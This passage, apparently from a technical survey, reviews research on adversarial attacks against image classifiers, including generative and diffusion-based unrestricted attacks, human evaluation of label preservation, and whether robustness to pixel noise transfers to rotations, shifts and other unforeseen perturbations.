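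The attacker then looks for a latent code that gives, say, a picture of a 3 that the classifier f reads as an 8. With 3 as the source class and 8 as the target class, Song and colleagues minimise

−log f(target | g(z, source)) + λ₁·L₁ − λ₂·log c(source | g(z, source)).

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The second keeps the search near a random starting code z⁰, where

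L₁ = (1/m)·Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

and m is the length of the code. Each number can move by ε at no cost and pays for any further movement. Without this term, the search might find the same picture every time. The third term is meant to preserve the true label. It uses a separate classifier c, trained along with the generator, and falls as c becomes more confident that the picture shows a 3. But c is a neural network too, and the search could fool it as well as f. Song and colleagues assume that the two classifiers' mistakes are mostly unrelated.

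They therefore also had five crowd workers label each image, and took the majority vote as its true label. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image looked wrong or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes were correct, so the method is reliable on clear images. An attack counted as a success only if the workers gave the image its intended label and the classifier did not.

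Song and colleagues tested this attack on three adversarially trained classifiers: one for MNIST, one for the house numbers of SVHN and one that sorts the celebrity faces of CelebA into female and male. The attack succeeded on 85.2% of images for MNIST, 84.2% for SVHN and 91.1% for CelebA, compared with 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% for PGD attacks within a norm budget. The figures are not directly comparable, because the generated images had to produce a particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted as a success for PGD. This harder requirement makes the generator's advantage more striking.

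The generated digits also fooled two MNIST classifiers with certified robustness. The stronger one was proven to be fooled on at most 5.8% of digits by L-infinity changes of up to 0.1, but 88.8% of the generated images fooled it. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only images close to the original digits.

The images did not look fully natural. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They picked out PGD images 92.9% of the time when the perturbation budget was large enough to fool the same classifier about as often as the generated digits did.

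The digits also fooled other models less often. An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 92.7% of the confirmed MNIST images, although all of them had fooled the network the attack targeted.

### Diffusion models

The early generators worked well for digits and small faces but poorly for detailed photographs. Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which are networks trained to predict the noise added to real pictures. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until an image appears.

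To attack an existing photograph, the attacker first inverts it, running the diffusion process backwards to find a noisy latent from which the model would reproduce the photograph almost exactly. The attacker then changes the latent slightly so that the finished picture will raise the classifier's loss. Finally, the diffusion model denoises the changed latent to produce a picture. Because this model has learned what real images look like, the later denoising steps tend to turn the attacker's changes into plausible details, such as a different pattern of leaves in the background.

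Other attacks alter the image during denoising. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies a PGD attack after each step, with an L2 budget smaller than the amount of noise at that step. To protect the main object, it estimates which parts of the photograph matter most to the classifier's answer and replaces them with a noisy copy of the original at every step, so most of the changes end up in the background. These estimates come from the classifier under attack, so if that classifier relies on the background, the method may protect the wrong region. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also mixes a reference image back in at each step.

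In *AdvDiffuser*, Chen, Gao and colleagues report success rates close to 100% against the most robust models on RobustBench. They also attacked Song and colleagues' adversarially trained face classifier with faces generated from scratch, and succeeded 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the older generator. However, the older figure counts only faces that people had confirmed, while Fazlija and colleagues list *AdvDiffuser* among the papers that used only automated scores to evaluate their images. Some of the eight-point difference may therefore come from faces that people would have rejected.

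Jiang and colleagues found that even a little noise in the latent could make the finished picture stop resembling the original. They therefore first train a small add-on to the diffusion model on the one photograph they want to attack, so that the model reproduces it more faithfully even from a disturbed latent. They then attack in ten rounds, each time moving every number in the latent by 0.04 in the direction that raises the loss of a classifier they have access to. This keeps every number within 0.4 of its starting value. They also steer the last ten denoising steps towards a wrong answer.

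They made these images to fool an ordinary vision transformer, then tested them on twelve defences. Some were adversarially trained models, and others cleaned the image before classifying it. The table shows the share of images misclassified, both on average across the twelve defences and by the most modern adversarially trained model, a vision transformer. ACA is an earlier diffusion attack from 2023.

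| Attack | Average of twelve defences | Adversarially trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| tAdv | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| cAdv | 20.1% | 20.6% |
| Natural Color Fool | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| ACA | 57.5% | 51.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 70.2% | 42.1% |

The average makes adversarial training look weaker than it is. The other three adversarially trained models learned from one-step attacks generated using other networks, which gives little protection against stronger attacks, and they misclassified 71% to 74% of the new images. The transformer misclassified 42%, which suggests that stronger adversarial training helps even against changes it was not designed for, though that rate is still high for an attacker with no access to the model.

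An attacker who can submit images to the target model does not need a substitute model. The attack in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probabilities that the target returns. It inverts the photograph through the last five denoising steps. At each step it tries small random changes to the latent, measures how the target's probabilities change, and adjusts the latent accordingly. With at most 720 queries per image, the attack lowered the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6%. All four are older Inception-type networks, so the result is weak evidence about the current leaders on RobustBench.

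A stronger version lowered accuracy to 5.5%. At each step, it guides the diffusion model to make the picture a little more like the class that the target currently ranks second. If the target ranks wolf first and husky second, the attack makes the wolf look more like a husky. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that this can change the content of the picture. If the animal ends up looking like a husky, the classifier's new answer is correct.

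### Who decides that the label is unchanged?

Any of these attacks can change an image's true label unnoticed, because a program cannot check that label. Searching for classifier errors makes such a change more likely. A generator may produce a clear digit nearly every time from random latent codes, but the attack searches for codes whose images the classifier labels differently from what was intended. Badly drawn digits easily cause this disagreement, so the search tends to find them.

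Song and colleagues' results show how much omitting a human check can inflate a success rate. For each of the ten digits, they collected 1,000 generated images that fooled the weaker of the two certified MNIST classifiers. The success rate would be 100% without a human check, but crowd workers confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the images.

For the digit 1, they confirmed only 483 of 1,000, so a purely automatic test would have reported a success rate more than twice as high. The other 517 were unreadable or looked like a different digit. If an image meant to be a 1 looks like a 7 and the classifier answers 7, the classifier is correct. The 1s account for almost 40% of all rejected images, which an overall average would not show.

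Few papers run this test. According to Fazlija and colleagues, many papers on unrestricted attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, don't evaluate image quality at all, and many others rely on automated scores. Jiang and colleagues used five such scores and also compared example images by eye. Chen, Cheng and colleagues relied mainly on FID, which measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ. A low FID means the attacked images resemble real photographs as a group, but it doesn't show that a particular picture still contains a wolf.

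Fazlija and colleagues tested how well these scores match human judgement. They ran six attacks against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and recruited 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images from one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | What it changes | Share of images that fooled the model | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unaltered |
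|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | Hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour, through hints | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour, region by region | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion latent | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion sampling | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion latent | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

None of the attacks produced images that came close to passing as unaltered. The smallest difference between the two mean ratings, for AdvPP, was 1.1, far above the study's tolerance of 0.2. People most easily spotted the attack that fooled the model most often, and the attack they found most convincing hardly ever fooled it. Attacking a robust model may require larger changes, so attacks on an ordinary model might produce better-looking images.

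Taken together, the automated scores ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order to people, with Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last. One reason may be that some scores are insensitive to the changes an attack makes. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.98 out of 1 for cAdv on SSIM, a common measure of how similar two pictures are in structure, although people in the other study found its colours obviously false. The two studies attacked different models, but cAdv preserves structure by design, so a high SSIM is weak evidence that its images look real.

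Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper judge. It correctly rated 95% of the Natural Color Fool images as modified, but only 29% of the AdvPP images. Rating a full set of about 3,000 images cost around $5, compared with £215 for a human study. The expense of human studies helps explain why so many researchers skip them.

Even this careful study did not record what people thought the pictures showed. People may still clearly recognize a lizard in an image that looks heavily edited, and an image that looks real may show a different animal. Fazlija and colleagues observed that ACA often produces an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, with the main object drawn in an abstract way. ACA was the most successful attack on the robust transformer in Jiang and colleagues' test. Some of those successes may be pictures whose subject people could no longer name,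 and finding out how many would require a vote like the one Song and colleagues used.

The organisers of a 2021 competition invited teams to fool ImageNet classifiers with unrestricted changes, including large and visible ones, and ranked the teams by a score that combined attack success with image quality. Liu, Zhang and Zhang describe their winning method in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). They report finishing first of 1,559 teams and beating the runner-up by 4.59% in final score and 23.91% in average image quality.

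For each picture, their method searched for the smallest pixel budget that would still fool the target. The best entry in a contest for unrestricted attacks therefore kept its pixel changes as small as possible. This makes sense if judges mark down visible changes, but we learn little from such a contest about the larger changes that "unrestricted" allows. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in their bird-or-bicycle contest by having people judge only what a picture showed.

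### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker can avoid the problem of preserving the label by using unmodified photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected real photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and discarded every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The remaining 7,500 form a test set called ImageNet-A. They show, for instance, animals against unusual backgrounds or objects that fill only a small part of the frame. People have checked the labels, so they are as reliable as those in any ordinary test set.

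DenseNet-121, a network not used to select the photographs, classified only about 2% of them correctly. Different networks trained on ImageNet therefore share many weaknesses, and an attacker could exploit them just by choosing the right photograph. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of attack content-constrained.

Accuracy on ImageNet-A has since risen sharply. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, reached 77% in 2021. CoCa, a larger Google model trained on more data, reached 90% in 2022, and Meta's Perception Encoder reached 92.6% in 2025. None of the three was trained specifically on hard examples, so varied data and larger models seem to have removed most of these errors.

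That progress doesn't carry over directly to attacks, because ImageNet-A is a fixed collection, chosen to fool a ResNet-50. Someone who repeated the selection against the Perception Encoder would keep only the photographs it misclassifies, so its accuracy on the new collection would be zero. An attacker can always choose pictures this way, although finding enough of them takes longer with a better model.

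## Does robustness to one kind of attack protect against the other?

A network unaffected by any change irrelevant to the label would withstand both invisible noise and a small rotation of the image. Adversarial training exposes a network to only some of these changes. Researchers test how far the resulting robustness extends by training a network against one kind of attack and evaluating it on another.

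### Training on noise, testing on rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid search on networks trained against L-infinity PGD attacks. The table compares these with ordinary networks.

| Network | Unaltered | One random transformation | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained on noise | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
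| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on noise | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the network trained on noise did far worse than the ordinary one because it handled shifts poorly. Under shifts alone, its accuracy was 34%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. Under rotations alone, the two networks had about the same accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, training on noise made little difference. The noise-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one under the full grid and slightly worse under shifts or rotations alone, but its accuracy was also lower before the attack. Of the pictures each network classified correctly before the attack, the noise-trained network still got 74% right under shifts and 26% under rotations, compared with 71% and 27% for the ordinary network.

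Testing only with the gradient attack on rotations and shifts gives a misleading comparison of the two CIFAR-10 networks. The attack cut the accuracy of the network trained on noise to 33%, but that of the ordinary network only to 63%, which suggests that training on noise made the network much more vulnerable. Yet both networks fail almost completely when every rotation and shift in the grid is tried. Training on noise may smooth the loss, which would help the gradient attack find harmful angles, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

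They describe robustness to noise and robustness to rotations and shifts as "largely orthogonal". They also added PGD noise to rotated and shifted pictures, and the losses in accuracy were roughly additive. This suggests that the attacks exploit separate weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether training against one helps against the other. "Orthogonal" fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the MNIST ones, where training on noise did harm. The evidence is also thin, because it includes only one noise-trained network for each of two sets of tiny images and none for ImageNet.

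A second study, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), gives some support, using the same comparison with different networks. On CIFAR-10, training on noise raised accuracy under the grid search from 5.9% to about 9%. On MNIST, the ordinary network already had 0% accuracy under the grid search, so training on noise could not lower it. In the opposite direction, networks trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L-infinity noise on both datasets.

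### A task in which no classifier withstands both

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for one simple task, robustness to one kind of attack rules out robustness to another. The task has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture is represented by a list of d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₀, is a strong clue to the class. It equals y with probability at least one half, and −y otherwise. The other numbers, x₁ to x_d, are weak clues. Each comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

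For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. A single weak clue predicts the label barely better than chance, but a classifier that adds all the clues and returns the sign of the total is right about 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.04, can reverse all the weak clues. If the picture belongs to class 1, lowering all the weak clues by 0.04 makes them look exactly like those of class −1. The same budget hardly affects x₀, so a classifier that relies on x₀ is safe from this attacker. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can change x₀ from 1 to −1, but reversing the weak clues would take a budget of 10,000 × 0.04 = 400. Against this second attacker, the classifier should rely on the weak clues.

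Using both kinds of clue doesn't solve the problem. After the L-infinity attack, a picture of class 1 has the x₀ of class 1 and the weak clues of class −1. After the L1 attack, a picture of class −1 has the same combination. The two pictures are indistinguishable but have opposite correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least one half, which is no better than giving every picture the same label. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

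For rotations and shifts, they arrange the numbers in a grid and let x₀ vary a little around y. The weak clues are interchangeable, so moving the picture matters only because it moves x₀. With shifts of up to three pixels each way, x₀ can end up in any of 49 positions, hidden among weak clues. A classifier can ignore all 49 positions and use the remaining weak clues, but then L-infinity noise defeats it. If x₀ can move to N positions, the average error over the two attacks is at least

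1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks towards zero as N grows. Noise and spatial attacks are therefore nearly mutually exclusive in this task.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their task is much simpler than classifying real data. The proof relies on a strong clue that occupies a single pixel and looks like its neighbours once it has moved. When a panda in a photograph is moved, its shape moves with it and stays just as visible. The theorem shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, but experiments are needed to measure how severe the conflict is for real pictures.

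### Training on several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a network against several attacks. Both run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy then trains on the resulting image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them.

They tested the networks against an attacker who picks the more harmful of two attacks for each picture. Without a trade-off, one network could match the specialised network for each attack, so its accuracy against this attacker could be as high as the lower of the two specialised accuracies. The table compares this ceiling with the result of the "max" strategy. The last column shows accuracy against an attacker who mixes the two attacks in one picture.

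| Data and attacks | Ceiling without a trade-off | Attacker picks one | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity noise and rotations with shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise and rotations with shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise and L1 noise | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Training on both attacks protects against both far better than training on one. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both noise and rotations with shifts reached 65.7% accuracy against them, compared with 8.7% for a network trained only on noise. Training on both still fell 5 to 8 points short of the ceiling in these three cases.

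At least part of this shortfall comes from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh point out that rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures are easy to recognise by their black edges. A program could send pictures with black edges to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise. Its accuracy averaged over the two attacks would be about 77%, the best that the two specialised networks allow, compared with 73% for the better of the jointly trained networks. But an attacker could defeat this program by rotating a picture slightly and then adding noise, because the network trained on rotations has no robustness to noise.

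The mixed attack splits its budget between the two changes. For example, an attack that uses half the noise budget can rotate the picture by at most 15° and shift it by at most 1.5 pixels. Even so, the mixed attack lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points more than an attack that used only one kind of change per picture. Mixing L-infinity and L1 noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference. They proved that, for a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise is no stronger than using the better one alone, and networks behave roughly linearly close to a picture.

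*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reached a similar result with later training methods. Its best joint method did not match the specialised networks on the attacks those networks specialised in, but matched them when the attacker added noise to a rotated and shifted image.

Joint training can also fail in a way that the usual tests miss. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 noise, and it appeared to withstand all three, but its accuracy was 52% under attacks that use no gradients. The network had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a few of them far enough, but PGD doesn't find these changes because the gradient at a black pixel is zero.

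### Random rotations instead of the worst ones

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues used a milder test in *Can we have it all?* (2021), rotating each picture by a random angle of up to 180° instead of searching for the worst angle. The table gives their results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Under PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered | Randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 92.9% | 34.0% |
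| Rotations only | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise only | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Noise added to rotated pictures | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Noise first, then rotations | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotations first, then noise | 45.8% | 81.0% | 33.2% |
| Rotations first, then both in growing strength | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

Training for one kind of robustness and then the other failed completely, because the network lost the first as it gained the second. Training on noisy, rotated pictures gave the network some of both kinds, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 55%.

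Kamath and colleagues got better results by increasing the difficulty gradually. They widened the range of rotations from 120° to 150° and then 180°, while raising the noise budget from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. After some earlier training on rotations, a network trained this way scored higher in all three columns than the one trained on noisy, rotated pictures from the start. It still scored 8 points below the network specialized for noise when tested under noise, and 21 points below the network specialized for rotations when tested on rotated pictures.

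They also report a gradual trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Training networks on wider ranges of rotation reduced the amount of noise needed to change their answers, and training them on larger noise budgets made random rotations change their answers more often. They found this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and in networks with built-in rotation symmetry.

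The trade-off looks smaller in the table. Training on noise lowered accuracy on rotated pictures only from 34.0% to 33.1%, although it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13 points. Training on rotations could hardly reduce robustness to noise at a budget of 8/255, because the ordinary network had almost none. The loss is larger when one network has to learn both.

Their theoretical argument also uses one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue x₀ sits at the centre and is right with probability p. The weak clues follow a pattern of plus and minus signs, which a rotation moves around. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* sets the noise budget at 4/√d, enough to reverse every weak clue. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on rotated pictures is at most

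ηp/(1 − p).

Here η is the error rate under noise. If p is 0.75, a classifier with 75% accuracy under noise can have at most 0.25 × 0.75/0.25 = 75% accuracy on rotated pictures. This limit is much weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's because it allows moderate accuracy under both noise and rotation. In this task the rotation never hides the strong clue. The limit arises because a classifier that withstands noise has to depend on x₀, which is sometimes wrong.

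### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

Joint training requires the developer to know the attacks in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to measure robustness to attacks that a network was not trained on. They used six attacks: L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of a picture, and artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). In each case, the attacker uses gradients to find the most harmful settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake.

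Raw accuracy would depend on how strong the benchmark's designers made each attack. For each attack, Kang and colleagues therefore added up the network's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by the best total that adversarial training against that attack could achieve. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained specifically against that attack. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

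On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an ordinary network scored 14.0 against attacks other than L-infinity noise. L-infinity training with a budget of 4/255 raised this score to 42.3, but larger budgets reduced it, to 31.8 at 32/255. Over the same range of budgets, the score against L-infinity noise rose from 72 to 88. A developer who tested only with L-infinity noise would therefore have chosen a network that scored lower against other attacks. Training with too large a budget can also make a network ignore changes to an image that alter its true label.

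L2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7. One L2-trained network outperformed an L-infinity-trained one on both the score (46.8 against 42.2) and accuracy on unaltered pictures (82.3% against 79.8%), so lower accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't explain L2 training's lead. Training on both kinds of noise took twice the computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training picture without any attack, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2.

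Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper, writing 18 new attacks and adapting the flow-field attack of Xiao and colleagues. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters the picture x according to a list of settings δ. In the Wood attack, for example, the settings control a pattern of rings laid over the picture. PGD searches for the most harmful δ within a norm budget, so the norm limits the settings, not the pixel change.

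The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy on full ImageNet under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Kaleidoscope, one of the attacks, lays coloured polygons over the picture. The table gives some of the results. Kaufmann and colleagues also ran a study with people to check that the attacked pictures still showed the same thing.

| Network | Unaltered | L-infinity noise, 4/255 | UA2 | Elastic | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
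|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 11.9% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Swin-base, ordinary | 85.3% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 31.4% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 26.3% | 52.6% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 42.6% | 14.3% | 46.2% |

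Norm-bounded training clearly improves a ResNet-50's accuracy against attacks not used in training, though that accuracy stays low. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its lead in this table comes entirely from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L2 and L-infinity networks both average about 10% accuracy. The JPEG attack limits the size of changes to an image's frequencies instead of its pixels, so it is closer to ordinary noise than warping or coloured polygons are.

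The leading network, DINOv2, is a large vision transformer that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, without adversarial training. It was much more robust than the noise-trained ViT-base to warping and polygons, but less robust to JPEG. The ordinary Swin-base had no robustness to noise but also withstood warping better than the noise-trained ViT-base. These networks differ in design, size or training data, and the table cannot show which of these explains the results. It does show that a network can withstand many unforeseen attacks fairly well without being robust to L-infinity noise, although even DINOv2 failed on more than two thirds of the attacked pictures.

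### Replacing the pixel norm with a learned distance

If robustness extends only to changes that resemble those in training, a developer could train on a much broader set of changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed this, and Kaufmann and colleagues list its defence among those that aim to generalise to new attacks.

Their method, perceptual adversarial training, measures the distance between two pictures with a neural network that has already learned to recognise images. The program runs both pictures through this network and records the values that its inner layers produce. After scaling, these values form a long list φ(x) for each picture, and the distance is

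d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Training then works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker may make any change that keeps d(x, x′) within the budget. A slight warp or a change of colour can have a large pixel norm but a small learned distance, so the attacker can use it. In a study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the learned distance agreed fairly well with participants' judgements of how visible a change was.

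They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class ImageNet subset with five kinds of attack, including norm-bounded noise, warping and recolouring. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best on each picture, their networks had more than twice the accuracy of the next best model, although the networks hadn't been trained on any of the five. This is better evidence of transfer than any result for a pixel norm. But the warping attack used a flow field, which bends a picture locally, so the result doesn't establish robustness to turning or shifting the whole picture.

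The learned distance can also be too large for changes that people barely notice, such as a one-pixel shift, because the network that computes it can be very sensitive to them. If so, these changes fall outside the budget and the training never covers them. Tramèr and colleagues' proof that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier also applies to learned distances.

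### Which kinds of robustness transfer

The evidence does not suggest that training on L-infinity noise protects against rotations and shifts, or the reverse. Networks trained on noise had below 10% accuracy under the grid search over rotations and shifts in both studies, and networks trained on rotations and shifts had zero accuracy under noise. This evidence comes from small images and older networks, so larger networks trained on more varied data might behave differently.

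There is better evidence that robustness to norm-bounded noise transfers to other pixel-level distortions, but the transfer is partial. It is strongest for changes that resemble noise, such as the JPEG attack, and almost absent for the coloured polygons of the Kaleidoscope attack, at least in a ResNet-50.

Results from 2025 on unrestricted attacks are just as uneven. In Fazlija and colleagues' test, some attacks rarely fooled an adversarially trained network, while one nearly always did. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that norm-bounded training makes some of these attacks harder, but high robust accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't predict how well a network will resist any particular one.

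## Can a classifier be too robust to norm-bounded changes?

A classifier that gives every picture the same label withstands any attack that tries to change its answer, but it is useless because an attacker could replace the panda with a bus and the label would stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues used this extreme case in 2019 to argue that a classifier can become robust by ignoring what a picture shows. Training against norm-bounded attacks teaches a classifier to give the same label to every picture within the budget of a training picture. If one of those pictures shows something else, the classifier learns to mislabel it.

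They also gave a more realistic example, a digit classifier that turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before a neural network processes the image. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so noise within the usual budgets rarely changes the network's input. But an attacker can add grey strokes of value 0.45 to a 1 so that people read it as a 4. The thresholding step erases those strokes, and the network receives the original 1.

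### What ordinary networks ignore

Networks can also be too invariant after ordinary training. In 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible ImageNet classifier, which converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. A thousand of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the label. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet-18.

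Researchers combined the class scores that an invertible network gave one picture with the numbers it computed for a second picture but did not use to classify it, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same thousand class scores as the first. Using gradients to match the scores produced nearly the same result with an ordinary ResNet-152.

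Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Once a few features predict the label well enough, minimizing cross-entropy doesn't require the network to use the others. In one test, they added a single pixel to each MNIST training digit, and the pixel's position identified the class. An ordinary ResNet classified the training digits perfectly but misclassified 73.8% of test digits that lacked the pixel.

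Their remedy adds a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trains the network to make this prediction impossible. The information about the label then has to go into the class scores. In the test with the extra pixel, the remedy lowered the error rate of their reversible network from 57.1% to 34.7%.

A classifier that ignores part of its input can be too sensitive as well as too invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) used points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier had to identify which sphere a point was on, but it measured the point's distance from the centre using only 490 coordinates. It was almost perfect on random points, because the ten missing coordinates rarely matter.

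An attacker can slide a point along the outer sphere until more of its length lies in the ten ignored coordinates. The classifier then computes a shorter distance and wrongly labels the point "inner". The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates, and the classifier still labels it "inner". Ignoring these coordinates therefore makes the classifier too sensitive for points on the outer sphere and too invariant for points on the inner one.

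### Why no budget rules out both failures

The 2018 experiments on pictures put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues considered only a classifier's final answer, and there an unlimited change makes the attack trivial. To attack an 8, one could submit any other digit that the classifier happens to mistake for an 8. They therefore added a budget. For a correctly classified picture x, an invariance-based adversarial example is a picture x′ such that

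f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The condition O(x′) ≠ ⊥ means that people must see a different class in x′, so ruining the picture does not count.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. For the goldfinch photograph, suppose that ε* is 19, the L2 norm of the change that put a pineapple in the bird's place. Random noise with a norm of 20 leaves the goldfinch clearly visible, so the noisy goldfinch lies further from the original than the pineapple does. The norm is therefore misaligned with the oracle, and a developer who trains a robust model has two options:

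- With a budget below 19, the training does not cover the noise of norm 20, so the model may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch. It would then be too sensitive.
- With a budget of 19 or more, a model that meets the training goal must answer "goldfinch" for the pineapple. It is then too invariant.

The argument shows that no budget can guarantee the absence of both failures, but a model could still avoid both. A perfect classifier would, and a model trained with a small budget might happen to cope with larger noise. A developer also has to choose one budget for all pictures, although ε* differs from picture to picture.

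A distance aligned with the oracle would avoid the dilemma, but it is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled example of each of the ten digits would be enough to classify every other image correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. The proof doesn't rule out distances that approximate human judgement better than pixel norms do.

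### Turning one digit into another within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust models make this mistake by changing MNIST digits until people read them differently. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models withstood large norm-bounded changes.

Their automated L0 attack looks for the fewest pixels that turn, say, an 8 into a 3:

1. Take the training digits that are not 8s, and make many copies of each by rotating, shifting, slanting and resizing it slightly.
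2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels.
3. Group the pixels that differ strongly into connected regions, and apply every combination of these regions to the 8. Three regions give eight candidates.
4. Use an image generator to estimate which candidate looks most like a real digit, and keep that one.

The last two steps halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels. The simpler L-infinity attack picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

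Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

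The difference between 37% and 88% at the same budget shows how much the automated attack misses, so a low success rate for an automated attack is poor evidence that a budget is safe.

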